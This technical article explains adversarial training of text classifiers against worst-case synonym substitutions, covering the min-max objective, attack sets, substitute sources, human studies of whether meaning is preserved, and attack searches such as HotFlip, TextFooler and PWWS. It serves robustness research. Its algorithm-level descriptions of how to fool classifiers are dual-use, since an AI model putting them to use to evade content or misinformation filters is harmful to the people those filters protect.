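# Adversarial training against worst-case word substitutions in language models

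## What does it mean to train a model against the worst case?

Adversarial training against word substitutions trains language models to give the same answer when someone swaps words in the input for near-synonyms. Most of the research concerns text classifiers, which assign a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A classifier can label nine reviews in ten correctly and still change its answer when someone swaps a few words in a way that makes no difference to a human reader.

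In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this on a review that begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors." Their classifier labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. They then replaced five words, changing "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once and, later in the review, "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier labelled the edited review positive with 59.8% confidence.

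An obvious remedy is to train on altered reviews as well as the originals. There are far too many altered reviews to train on them all, so adversarial training uses whichever one the current model handles worst.

### Embeddings, loss and ordinary training

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first converts each word to its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) stored in a table. Alzantot and colleagues used embeddings of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have nearby embeddings, even if their meanings differ. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in an ordinarily trained model, because both adjectives go with the same nouns.

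The rest of the network turns the sequence of embeddings into a probability for each label. Write $x$ for the text, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the parameters, the numbers that training can adjust. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on that example. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. For the original review, that probability was 0.78, so the loss was about 0.25. After the five changes, the probability was 0.402 and the loss was about 0.91.

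Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the examples come from and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, which in practice is taken over a training set. The standard algorithm is stochastic gradient descent, which takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to $\theta$ (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), moves $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure does not check how the loss on a training review changes when "terrible" is replaced with "horrific".

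Two datasets recur in the experiments on text. IMDB, Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, contains 25,000 strongly positive or negative film reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), contains 570,152 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether one sentence entails the other, contradicts it or does neither.

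### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by changing one thing in the formula for average loss. An adversary may alter each example, within limits, before it reaches the model, and what counts is the loss on the altered version:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

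They worked on images, where $x$ is a list of pixel brightnesses. The adversary adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of the same length, chosen from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed perturbations. In their main experiments, $\mathcal{S}$ contained every perturbation that changed no pixel by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$.

The maximum inside the brackets is the worst-case loss on one example. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that attains it, which is the same task as attacking the model. The outer minimisation trains the model by choosing $\theta$ to lower the average of these maxima. Each update to $\theta$ can change which perturbation is worst, so the search has to be repeated during training.

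The formulation is attractive because a good solution would come with a guarantee. If the worst-case loss on an example is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, then the correct label has more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no allowed attack can change the answer, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee covers only perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a talk on the work, Mądry accordingly listed being precise about the threat model as his first principle, which means deciding what the model should be secure against and what it may remain vulnerable to.

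Mądry and colleagues traced the idea of training against the worst case to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 published work on minimising the maximum risk, and to robust optimisation, the field that studies decisions whose worst outcome is as good as possible. The opponent in Wald's rule represents uncertainty, but for a spam filter it may be an actual spammer.

The adversary in the formula maximises cross-entropy, but what matters is whether the model predicts the wrong label. With two labels this makes no difference, because the input with the highest loss is misclassified if any allowed input is. With three labels, as in SNLI, the input with the highest loss can be classified correctly even when another allowed input is misclassified. Suppose one alteration leaves the correct label with probability 0.40 and the wrong labels with 0.30 each, while another leaves the correct label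 with 0.45 and the wrong labels with 0.50 and 0.05. The first has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second is misclassified. For this reason, Cevher proposed in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a lecture on his group's research, that the adversary should maximise the margin by which a wrong label beats the correct one, while the model is still trained with cross-entropy.

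### Searching for the worst input

No formula gives the worst $\delta$ for a neural network. As a function of the input, the loss has many separate peaks, and a search that only ever climbs may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this application goes uphill:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

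The altered image after $t$ steps is $x^t$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is now taken with respect to the input, with the parameters fixed, and shows how the loss responds to a slight change in each pixel's brightness. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This may move the image out of the permitted region. The projection $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ returns it to the nearest permitted point, here by limiting each pixel's total change to $\varepsilon$. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

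The loss PGD finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. To gauge how much higher the true maximum might be, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual test images, using 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at many different local maxima, about as far apart as random points in the region, but the final losses were closely clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They also acknowledged that an isolated, much higher maximum could exist where gradients do not lead, a caveat Mądry repeated in his talk.

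### Updating the parameters

Suppose the search has found the worst perturbation $\delta^*$. It is not obvious how $\theta$ should now change, because $\delta^*$ itself depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about the derivatives of maxima, covers this situation. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss on one example. If the loss is differentiable in $\theta$, with a gradient that varies continuously, if $\mathcal{S}$ is compact (a closed and bounded region, say, or any finite set), and if a single $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

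$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

One can differentiate the worst-case loss by treating the worst-case perturbation $\delta^*$ as fixed. Training therefore consists of finding the worst input, replacing the original with it, and taking an ordinary gradient step, which lowers the worst-case loss if the step is small enough.

Real networks do not meet these conditions. Many contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and otherwise pass the input through, and these put kinks in the loss where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues dismissed this problem, arguing that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only a local maximum, not the true one. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the training step still makes progress against an adversary confined to that region. This is a much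 weaker guarantee than the one that motivated the formulation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" for this reason, and justifies the method by its performance in practice.

The requirement of a single maximiser matters more. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to a corollary that Mądry and colleagues had stated without this requirement. The corollary said that the step against the gradient at *any* maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, even if other perturbations tie with it.

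A made-up example shows how training on a single worst-case word can fail. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and an attacker can replace "terrible" with either "horrific" or "dreadful". The loss is $1 + a + 2b$ with "horrific" and $1 + a - 2b$ with "dreadful", so both losses are 1 at $a = b = 0$. The gradient for "horrific" is $(1, 2)$, and a gradient descent step of size 0.1 gives $a = -0.1$ and $b = -0.2$. The loss with "horrific" falls to 0.5, but the loss with "dreadful" rises to 1.3, which increases the worst-case loss. A smaller step reduces this increase but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging the gradients for the two words gives $(1, 0)$, and a step against that average lowers both losses. Latorre and colleagues' method also combines the gradients at several of the worst inputs.

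Exact ties may be rare among a finite number of sentences, but a near-tie has the same effect if the step is large enough. The experiment with 100,000 restarts found many distant peaks of almost equal height, so the evidence that made the inner search look reliable also counts against the textbook justification for the outer step. In practice the step seems to work anyway. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial images fall steadily during training. Latorre and colleagues reported that plain PGD training still did better than their corrected method on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common technique for rescaling values inside a network. They added that current theory cannot explain why.

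### What the method achieved on images

Mądry and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets. One was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where they let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of unmodified digits correctly, but only 6.4% after an FGSM attack. A network trained against PGD kept a clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) of 98.8%. It scored 89.3% against the strongest white-box attack they tried, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. A white-box attack can use the network's own parameters and gradients.

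CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, proved much harder. The allowed change was 8 brightness levels out of 255. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network in three ways and measured its accuracy on the test images:

| Training | Unmodified images | FGSM attack | PGD attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
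| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A network trained against FGSM withstood that attack almost perfectly but had no resistance to PGD. It was even more accurate on FGSM images than on unmodified ones, because it had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that a one-step attack produces. Testing it only against FGSM would have made it look robust.

Larger networks did better. On MNIST, a very small network trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make the same network accurate. On CIFAR10, making the layers ten times as wide raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, and its accuracy under the 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a boundary has to be more complicated to keep clear of a whole box around each image than to separate only the images themselves.

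The figures of 89.3% and 45.8% are upper bounds on robust accuracy, the share of images that no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify, because a stronger attack could only lower them. Mądry and colleagues thought in 2017 that secure networks were within reach. Robey, Latorre and colleagues judged in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that algorithms of this type had not produced enough robustness. They also pointed to robust overfitting, in which robustness on test data declines late in training even as it improves on the training data.

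### What breaks when the input is text

On paper the formulation carries over to text without trouble. Let $A(x)$ be the attack set, all the sentences that an attacker can make from $x$ by choosing a permitted word at each position. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, write the objective in essentially this form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\hat{x}\in A(x)} L(\theta, \hat{x}, y)\Big]$$

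Danskin's theorem still applies, because it requires derivatives only with respect to $\theta$, and a finite set of sentences is compact. The only difficulty is the inner maximisation.

PGD works by small steps, but there is no word a tenth of the way from "terrible" to "horrific". The loss does have a gradient with respect to the embeddings, so PGD could be run on those instead. Suppose each embedding had just two numbers, with "terrible" at $(-2, 1)$ and "horrific" at $(-1, 2)$. Adding 0.1 to each number for "terrible" gives $(-1.9, 1.1)$, which is not the embedding of any word. Projecting back to the nearest word returns "terrible" and undoes the step. A step long enough to reach "horrific" goes well beyond the small neighbourhood in which the gradient reliably predicts how the loss changes.

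Text also lacks a natural $\varepsilon$. If no pixel in an image changes by more than a few brightness levels, a person still sees the same picture, so the size of $\delta$ is a fair proxy for whether the label should stay the same. In text, as Alzantot and colleagues pointed out, every word change is visible. The distance between embeddings is not a reliable test of whether the meaning is preserved, because words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can have similar embeddings.

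The remaining option is to try every possible sentence, which is infeasible at any realistic length. With eight substitutes for each "terrible", the opening sentence of the review alone would have 729 versions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, put the median number of versions of an IMDB review at $10^{31}$, and training would have to find the maximum again every time a review came up.

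Miyato and colleagues, who brought adversarial training to text, perturbed the word embeddings. A perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word, so they presented their method only as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not as a defence against an attacker. Researchers who do want a defence have to replace the maximum loss with something they can compute. They can use the loss on the worst sentence that a search finds, which may be too low, or a provable upper bound on the loss, which may be far too high. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) instead ran a gradient search through a continuous region that contains the embeddings of all the permitted words, along with a great many points that are not words.

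## Which substitutions may the attacker make, and do they keep the meaning?

Attacks, upper bounds and continuous relaxations all need a list of the words an attacker may use. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) divides a word-substitution attack into collecting candidates for each word and then choosing among them. Adversarial training teaches a model to give the original label to every sentence the attacker can form from these candidates, so if a substitution changes the correct label, the model learns the wrong one.

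### The size of the attack set

Write a text of $L$ words as $x = x_1 \ldots x_L$. Jia and colleagues give each position $i$ a substitution set $S(x,i)$, which contains the permitted replacements and the original word $x_i$. The attack set is then

$$A(x)=\{\hat{x} : \hat{x}_i \in S(x,i)\ \text{for every } i\}$$

The attack set contains every text the attacker can make from a review by substituting words. Its size is the product of the number of choices at each word. A word with eight substitutes gives nine choices, counting the original, so 33 such words are enough to exceed $10^{31}$, the median attack set size for an IMDB review. The largest attack set Jia and colleagues found for a review had $10^{271}$ members.

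Many attacks also have a budget $b$, the number of words they may change:

$$A_b(x)=\{\hat{x}\in A(x) : \hat{x}_i \neq x_i \text{ at no more than } b \text{ positions}\}$$

If $n$ positions have $k$ substitutes each, this set has $\sum_{j=0}^{b}\binom{n}{j}k^j$ members. With 33 positions, eight substitutes each and a budget of $b = 3$, it has about 2.8 million members, far fewer than $10^{31}$.

Short sentences with few synonyms give much smaller sets. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews. No test sentence had more than 49 versions with one synonym swap, 674 with two or 5,136 with three. These are few enough to run a classifier on every version and find the true worst case, but Huang and colleagues could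 no longer do this at six swaps.

### Where the substitutes come from

Choosing substitutes from a word's nearest neighbours in ordinary embeddings would let the attacker replace "good" with "bad". Alzantot et al. and Jia et al. used counter-fitted embeddings instead. Counter-fitting, which Nikola Mrkšić and others introduced in 2016, adjusts existing embeddings to move synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart. It takes the synonym and antonym pairs from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. The counter-fitted embeddings only supply the list of substitutes, and the classifier uses its own embeddings.

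Alzantot and colleagues took a word's eight nearest neighbours and discarded any at a distance above 0.5. They then used a language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, to rank the rest in context, and kept the best four. Jia and colleagues also started from eight neighbours and a distance limit, but accepted a substitute if the log-probability of the passage from six words before it to six words after it fell by no more than 5. This test is lenient, because with natural logarithms the new passage can be up to about 148 times less probable than the old one.

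Researchers have also taken substitutes from other sources. Huang and colleagues used synonyms from PPDB and kept those with the same part of speech. The PWWS attack uses WordNet synonyms with no further filter. BERT-Attack and BAE consider the 48 or 50 words that BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, ranks as most likely for each position. More recently, attackers have prompted a large language model to swap in synonyms, a method that *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) includes among its baselines.

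Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the substitutes that these sources supply. They give the example of the review "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in this sense, but it also lists "urge" and "advocate" under another sense. PWWS draws substitutes from all of a word's senses. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in AG News, a set of news items sorted into four topics, and found that only about 20% matched the sense of the original word. About 75% were synonyms of the word in some other sense.

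The other sources of substitutes did worse. For each word that an attack had replaced, Chiang and Lee drew 30 candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and 30 from BERT. On average, the counter-fitted candidates included 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense. When BERT filled in a blank, the figures were 0.08 and 0.36. BERT proposes words that fit the blank even if they reverse the meaning, and "wonderful" fits most blanks that "terrible" does. These counts are somewhat harsh because they include only synonyms listed in WordNet, and nobody rated the other candidates. A list of 30 also includes words much further from the original than the eight neighbours that Jia and colleagues allowed.

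Filters catch some of the bad candidates. In Chiang and Lee's tests, similarity in the counter-fitted space scored 0.98 at separating true synonyms from antonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.63 at separating true synonyms from synonyms for the wrong sense of the word. Many attacks also require the altered sentence's embedding, a single vector for the whole sentence, to be similar to the original's. This hardly helps, because antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did.

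### Why the list depends only on the original sentence

The attack of Alzantot and colleagues changes one word at a time and chooses each set of candidates from the already altered text. It can therefore replace a word with a neighbour, then replace that neighbour with one of its own neighbours, and drift away from the original meaning. One change can also allow or rule out another, because the language model scores each candidate in the altered text. The attack set therefore depends on the order of the changes and has no simple definition.

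Jia and colleagues fixed every $S(x,i)$ in advance from the original sentence and allowed at most one substitution per position. This gives the product form above, in which the choice at each position is independent of the others. An upper bound on the loss requires a set specified before the search begins.

Drift can make an attack look much stronger than it is. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found it in TextFooler, a widely used attack that picks substitutes from 50 counter-fitted neighbours. TextFooler compares each new version of the text with the version just before it, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Hauser and colleagues kept the similarity thresholds but compared each version with the original text instead. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0%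 on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp reviews.

### Why synonyms cannot share one symbol

Representing all near-synonyms by a single embedding seems to be an easier defence. Swapping them would then not change the model's input, so robustness would need no adversarial training.

Jia and colleagues tested how much information would be lost by merging the embeddings of neighbouring words. For the guarantee to hold, every word must share an embedding with its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, these chains put 19,122 words in one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so a sentiment classifier could not work. Of the remaining words, 79% had no neighbours, so merging would not change them. Hauser and colleagues mention a milder defence, the Synonym Encoding Method, which gives each cluster of synonyms one embedding. They report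 that it works well but limits what the network can express.

The chains also show that counter-fitting cannot make every permitted swap harmless, even though it keeps "bad" off the list for "good". Suppose we put each word on the chain from "good" to "bad" into the sentence "This film was ___". The first sentence is positive and the last is negative, and each step between them is a permitted swap between neighbours. Unless the chain passes through words that express no opinion or do not fit the sentence, one of those swaps must reverse the label.

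### Do people still give the same label?

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews that had fooled their classifier, and 92.3% of the responses matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how similar the altered reviews were to the originals, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, which Alzantot and colleagues called a small difference, although it is not far from the middle of the scale.

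Jia and colleagues relied on this study when they adopted similar substitutes, but it covers only part of their attack set, because Alzantot and colleagues let the attack change at most 20% of the words in a review and Jia and colleagues set no limit. In one of their altered reviews, Jim Carrey "stars in this handsome movie" instead of "shines in this beautiful movie", and "incredible" becomes "unthinkable", but the reviewer still plainly likes the film. In another, "the worst movie" becomes "the toughest movie", which makes the reviewer's opinion much less clear.

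Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported that TextFooler also preserved meaning, grammar and the labels people gave. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, thought earlier studies were wrong to ask whether the original and altered texts were "similar", because two long texts that differ in a few words are similar even if those words reverse the meaning. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues considered acceptable. In one sentence about a film, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" with "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

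Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed on average that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. These changes cut the attack's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 85.0% to 13.9%. Some of the attacks they ruled out were probably legitimate, since Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted a number of swaps below the new thresholds.

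Hauser and colleagues gave the most pessimistic estimate, that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. They showed crowdworkers 100 swaps from each of four attacks, with the surrounding words, and counted a swap as valid if its average rating reached "somewhat agree" that the meaning was preserved. About 24% of TextFooler's swaps passed, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. An altered text counted as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a fraction $p$ of swaps are valid, a text with $i$ swaps has roughly a $p^i$ chance of being valid, which for TextFooler is 24% with one swap and 1.4% with three. The overall estimate averages this chance over the number of swaps in real attacks. The calculation wrongly treats swaps as independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this underestimates the share of attacks that change the meaning.

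This differs from the 92.3% reported by Alzantot and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. The training objective requires only that the label stay correct, and a swap can change the meaning without affecting the label. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) gives an example from AG News in which "Senate" replaces "Congress", so the story is about a different body but its topic is the same. In an example from *RTD-Guard* (2026), a police force's "fraud squad chief" becomes its "hoax battalion leiter", yet the item is still about an e-mail scam. Conversely, Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

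Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran the largest study of labels. They showed 378 people texts of up to 50 words from three sets of reviews, some unaltered and some altered by one of nine attacks. People gave the correct label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. The results for six of the attacks, including CLARE, which also uses a fill-in-the-blank model, differ greatly by the source of the substitutes:

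| Text | Source of substitutes | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | none | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| Jia and colleagues' version of the Alzantot attack | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | BERT | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Fill-in-the-blank model | 55.4% | 55.9% |

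People's accuracy with counter-fitted substitutes was statistically indistinguishable from their accuracy on unaltered text, but with BAE and CLARE it was little better than chance. TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted substitutes, therefore did well on labels but very badly in the estimate by Hauser and colleagues, and both results can be right. The label result is the relevant one for adversarial training on sentiment, and it favours the kind of substitution set that Jia and colleagues used. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between label accuracy and the share of words changed, which is somewhat reassuring, but that share only went up to 40%, and an attack set that doesn't limit the number of changed words can go well beyond that.

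Altered texts often look odd even when the original label still applies, as the last column shows. The oddness may be harder to notice in long texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested BERT-Attack on whole scientific papers, and readers identified the altered papers only half the time, no better than chance. Oddness does not make the training label wrong, and some attackers do not need to avoid it. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone distributing pirated documents, whose readers know that the text has been altered and do not care.

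Recent attacks vary widely in how often they preserve meaning. In a manual check of one attack, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that only 7% of the samples preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. That attack uses a fill-in-the-blank model and also deletes words. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) had a language model screen each replacement in questions put to large language models. People agreed that the meaning was the same in 98% and 94% of cases on two sets of arithmetic problems, and in 88% on a set of general reasoning questions. Such screening looks like a much better filter than sentence similarity, but it requires a model call for each candidate. For a set of $10^{31}$ sentences, one could screen the individual swaps but not every combination.

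### What invalid substitutions do to a worst-case objective

Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the attack set of a positive review is negative. This would have little effect if training sampled the set at random, but the inner maximisation searches for the sentence with the highest loss under the original label, "positive". A good model might give valid sentences a 95% probability of being positive, for a loss of 0.05, and correctly give the invalid one a 5% probability, for a loss of 3.0. The search then picks the invalid sentence, and the update trains the model to label it positive. A more accurate model gives such sentences a higher loss, which makes the search more likely to pick them.

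Some conflicts have no solution at all. Suppose a positive review $x$ and a negative review $x'$ have a sentence in common in their attack sets, perhaps because "passable" is a permitted substitute for both "good" and "mediocre". Let $q$ be the probability the model gives that sentence of being positive. The two worst-case losses then satisfy

$$\max_{\hat{x}\in A(x)} L(\theta,\hat{x},\text{positive}) + \max_{\hat{x}\in A(x')} L(\theta,\hat{x},\text{negative}) \;\geq\; -\ln q - \ln(1-q) \;\geq\; 2\ln 2.$$

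The right-hand side reaches its minimum at $q = 1/2$, where the model assigns equal probability to both labels. No parameters can bring both losses below $\ln 2$, the level that guarantees a correct answer, so no model can be robust on both reviews. Robust accuracy below 100% may therefore result from a flaw in the attack set rather than in the model.

The human studies mostly examined sentences that had already fooled a model. Those are the right sentences to study for this question, but they differ from the attack set as a whole. In a rare comparison, *Double Perturbation* (2021) found that annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap in 85% of original texts, but in only 71% of texts that a search had first altered to make the model vulnerable to the swap. This drop would be expected if searching for high loss also turns up invalid sentences, though the earlier alterations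 may themselves have made the texts harder to read.

There is little direct evidence about training. Morris and colleagues added altered sentences to a training set of film reviews and found that 7,382 examples from TextFooler lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while 825 from their stricter version raised it slightly. Neither effect was large, and the different numbers of examples could explain part of the difference in results. Jia and colleagues saw clean accuracy on IMDB fall from 89% to 81% when they trained one type of network against an upper bound on the worst-case loss. They suggested that the attack set might be adding noise, but a loose bound could also lower accuracy. They applied the language-model filter only when testing, to keep the model from specialising in one filter's choices, so they trained against a larger and presumably less clean set.

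The attacker cannot change a word that has no substitutes in the list, so a model can lower its worst-case loss by relying on such words, whether or not they are good evidence of sentiment. Jia and colleagues noticed this incentive and deleted all words in the IMDB reviews that were outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, but they kept words in the vocabulary that had no neighbours.

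## How is the worst combination searched for, and what does the search prove?

If an attack finds a sentence $\hat{x}$ in the attack set $A(x)$, then

$$L(\theta,\hat{x},y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in A(x)}L(\theta,x',y).$$

The right-hand side is the maximum over a set that includes $\hat{x}$, so any attack, however crude, gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The same is true of PGD on images.

Accuracy under attack, the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly after an attack, is likewise an upper bound on robust accuracy. If an attack finds a misclassified version of a review, the model is not robust on that review, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on that version. A failed attack proves nothing about the versions it did not try, and there are usually many. TextFooler queried BERT about 1,134 times per IMDB review, while the median review has $10^{31}$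 versions.

The inequality applies only to sentences in $A(x)$. If an attack finds a misclassified sentence outside $A(x)$, that doesn't show that the model misclassifies any sentence in $A(x)$.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

The simplest search runs the model on every possible single swap and keeps the worst. In a 200-word review with eight substitutes per word, choosing one swap takes 1,600 runs. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of every swap from one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes its gradient.

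Write $e_a$ for the embedding of word $a$ and $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Replacing $a$ with $b$ moves that embedding by $e_b - e_a$. If the loss were a linear function of the embedding, it would change by

$$\Delta_i(a\to b)\approx g_i^\top(e_b-e_a).$$

Suppose "terrible" is again at $(-2, 1)$ and "horrific" at $(-1, 2)$, and the gradient is $(0.3, -0.1)$. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" moves the embedding by $(1, 1)$, so HotFlip estimates that the loss will rise by $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. If "dreadful" is at $(-2.5, 0)$, the move is $(-0.5, -1)$ and the estimate is $-0.15 + 0.1 = -0.05$, so HotFlip would choose "horrific".

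To make several changes, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one. It can search greedily, keeping only the best text at each step, or use a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising texts and extends all of them. Making $r$ changes takes roughly $br$ forward and $br$ backward passes.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly for changing characters. On AG News, with a beam of 10 and a budget of 10% of the characters, it made a classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. They also tried it on words, with strict limits on the substitutes, and found only 41 successful attacks on SST, 2% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. This does not show that the classifier was robust on the other 98%, because the attacks made only one or two swaps and the search may have missed swaps that would have worked.

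Swapping a word can move the embedding outside the region where the gradient is reliable. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared three attacks on a classifier of Yelp reviews, each changing at most 20% of the words. Choosing substitutes by the first-order estimate succeeded on 9.1% of reviews, and a greedy search that ran the classifier on each candidate succeeded on 45.0%. The paper's own method used the size of the gradient only to pick five words at a time, then ran the classifier on combinations of substitutes for those words. It succeeded on 55.9% and took about a quarter as long as the greedy search. The gradient seems much more useful for finding which words matter than for choosing their replacements.

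Part of this advantage may be specific to their classifier, which randomly disabled 5% of its units even when classifying. Lei and colleagues noted that this noise could hide the effect of a single swap, while the effect of five was easier to detect.

### Changing the most important words first

Most word-substitution attacks are black-box, meaning they use only the model's outputs. TextFooler and PWWS save queries by ranking the words of a text once and then replacing them in that order.

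TextFooler scores each word's importance by deleting it and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. TextFooler skips very common words such as "the" and works through the rest from most to least important, running the model with each permitted substitute. If any substitutes change the predicted label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it picks the substitute that lowers the probability of the correct label most, if any lowers it, and continues to the next word.

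Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS, which ranks words by two quantities. The saliency $S_i$ is the fall in the correct label's probability when a marker for an unknown word replaces word $i$. The other quantity, $\Delta P_i$, is the fall when the most damaging synonym replaces it. The score is

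$$H_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\,\Delta P_i .$$

PWWS replaces a word early if the classifier relies on it and one of its synonyms greatly lowers the probability of the correct label. Saliency is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, and the most salient word gets at most 2.7 times the weight of a word with zero saliency. PWWS computes all the scores on the original text, then makes the swaps in order until the label changes, without checking whether each one still helps.

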